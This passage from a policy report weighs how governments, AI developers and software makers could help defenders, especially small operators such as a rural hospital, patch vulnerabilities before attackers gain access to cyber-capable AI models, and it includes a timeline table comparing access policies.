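The accelerator is mainly a matter of government policy. An energy company can't use an untried AI program on its control equipment, so the report recommended that governments provide realistic test systems, arrange supervised trials and help operators learn what the tools can do. IAPS's memo *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* expands on what governments could do to speed up adoption. The accelerator has the best chance of producing something a small operator can buy, but probably not before a single head start ends.

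If a model is so dangerous that its developer won't share it with more than a few people, the developer could offer testing as a service. It would use the model to imitate an attack by a hostile state on, say, a power company, and then explain to the company how it got in. Few human experts can run such a test, and it takes them weeks or months, so a capable model could make these tests available to many more organisations. The developer could also search widely used software for vulnerabilities and tell its makers what it found.

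The power company would have to give the tester access to systems it normally protects from everyone. If an intelligence agency does the testing, the company may fear that the agency will keep a flaw for its own use, or that regulators will punish the company for what the test reveals. The agency may refuse to explain an attack method it considers secret, and share only a censored account of what it learned. A private developer has fewer such secrets but must cover its costs, and could easily charge more than the organisations that need the service most can afford. An operator would reasonably want a written promise, before agreeing to be tested, that the tester will disclose every flaw to it by a fixed date and share nothing with regulators.

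Organizations that receive findings also need someone who knows what to do with them. NHS England, which runs much of the health service in England, learned of vulnerabilities in its software through Glasswing. In May 2026 it responded by removing public access to some of its code. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) puts the number of affected code repositories at nearly 200 to more than 850, depending on the source. Independent researchers had already copied the code, so removing it did little to stop a determined attacker, and it made it harder for outsiders to help with repairs. Within weeks the government's digital service published guidance that publicly funded code should normally stay open. The service advised fixing poor security practices, since closing the code would only conceal them.

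A small organisation without access to a tool usually gets the tool's results through a company that manages its security. OpenAI's plan for reaching hospitals and school districts relies on these companies, and TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that this makes them responsible for more of the oversight. It also makes them attractive targets, because an attacker who takes over one company's remote-management software may be able to enter all its customers' networks.

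Zorz reports that OpenAI imagines a more ambitious version, in which permanent scanning of the whole internet would warn a website's owner about a flaw or repair it automatically. OpenAI also asked whether governments and operators who have lost the password to a system they own should be able to use a vulnerability to get back in and patch it. Either would help with forgotten equipment. But an automatic repair can break the system, and whoever runs the scanner needs permission to repair someone else's system, which the owner of a forgotten website is unlikely to give.

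### Measures that don't depend on access

Many break-ins exploit weaknesses that attackers can find without a frontier model. Saxe lists administrator login pages that anyone on the internet can reach, accounts without a second login step, old software with known flaws, staff with more access than they need, and networks where an intruder can move freely between machines. These weaknesses are as useful to an attacker with a free model as to one with a stolen copy of Mythos.

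OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint published in October, recommends that governments require everyone who develops, hosts, offers or uses AI models to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in cybersecurity and stronger public institutions, and attributes decades-old problems to insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI published in August with more than 150 other organisations, is more practical. It asks governments to pay for defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and to give hospitals authorised testing and hands-on support. Where an operator can't patch a machine without interrupting a service, the letter recommends other controls, which could mean cutting the machine off from the rest of the network.

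OpenAI sells much of what it recommends, and governments that fund cyber-capable AI for defenders will be paying OpenAI or its competitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing very large stock market listings. These commercial interests don't make the advice wrong, and the letter doesn't only promote OpenAI's most expensive product. It also suggests using cheaper models for most work and saving frontier models for the hardest problems. But a government should ask for independent evidence that a subsidised model prevents more break-ins than the same money spent on technicians, backups and new equipment.

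Legal duties on software makers would put responsibility on the people who can repair a flaw for every customer. The European Union has gone furthest with its Cyber Resilience Act, whose requirements are mostly due to apply from December 2027. Makers of connected products will have to handle vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years, and turn on automatic security updates by default where practical. The law could do more for the owner of a cheap router than any access policy. It will also raise prices, and some small makers may leave the market or stop supporting a product as soon as the law allows. It does nothing for most products sold before it applies, unless the maker substantially changes them.

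Automatic updates are risky too, because one bad update can disable every machine that installs it, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Makers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small share of machines first. This delays the update by a few days, but it is still much faster than waiting nine weeks for people to install it themselves.

Funding maintenance looks cheap next to OpenAI's $1 billion programme. If each of the 4,458 reported but unpatched open-source flaws took a programmer two full weeks to fix, at an assumed $4,000 a week, fixing them all would cost about $36 million, less than 4% of the programme's value. The true cost could be several times higher. People also need time to learn a particular project well enough to change it safely, so the funding works much better as a steady salary for maintainers than as an emergency grant.

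### A rural hospital in the first six months

Suppose a 25-bed hospital in the rural United States has one technician. Its computers run Windows, and a large supplier keeps its patient records. A firm with four programmers supplies its laboratory-results program. Its CT scanner is twelve years old, and only the manufacturer may change the software. Doctors connect from home through a gateway that nobody has updated for two years.

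In this scenario, a new model goes only to chosen defenders. About 22 weeks later, an open-weight model matches it, and attackers have the same capability. A patch takes ten weeks to ship and another nine to install, based on Landolt and colleagues' averages. The other dates are assumptions.

| Measure | Effect on the hospital | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Second login step, tested backups, scanner on its own network | Stops many ordinary attacks and limits the damage from others | By week 4, or before the model appears |
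| Outside scan of the hospital's internet connections | Reveals the outdated gateway | About week 2 |
| Head start for Microsoft and the records supplier | Repairs arrive without any work by the hospital | From week 10, mostly complete by week 19 |
| Clear criteria and a decision in two weeks for the laboratory-software firm | The firm can repair its own program | Week 21, just in time |
| The same, but with a refusal and a 30-day appeal | The same repair | Week 25, about three weeks late |
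| Exclusive access that ends at week 20 | The firm gets the model at last | Week 39 |
| Release to everyone on the first day, with monitoring | The firm starts at once, but attackers may too | Week 19; attackers could have an exploit from about week 7 |
| Legal duties on manufacturers | The next scanner comes with a plan for repairs | When the hospital replaces the old one |

The technician would gain little from direct access to the model during these months. An experienced helper would probably achieve more in one week by updating the gateway, turning on the second login step and checking that the backups can restore a patient's record.

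Testing by a government team would help the hospital if its turn came early. But the United States has more than 1,300 small rural hospitals with the same official status as this one, and a team that tested 20 a week would need over a year to reach them all. The team would do better to start with the firms that supply the hospitals, because one test of the laboratory program could protect every hospital that uses it.

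Under any of these access policies, the scanner will stay unrepaired unless its manufacturer writes a fix. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for such fixes, but the requirement came too late to cover this scanner. Putting the scanner on a separate network is the only measure in the table that protects it within six months.

The terms of access matter most for the laboratory program. The firm has to start within about three weeks of the launch for its patch to reach the hospital before attackers catch up, but organisations in Glasswing's second group waited eight weeks. The three-week limit assumes that attackers need five months to catch up. If they needed seven, the firm could start as late as week 11. If they needed only four, even access on the first day would be too late for the average flaw.

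Those dates depend heavily on users taking nine weeks to install a patch. If the program updated itself within a week, the firm could start in week 11 even if attackers were only five months behind. The 30-day appeal would no longer leave the hospital exposed, because the repair would arrive in week 17.
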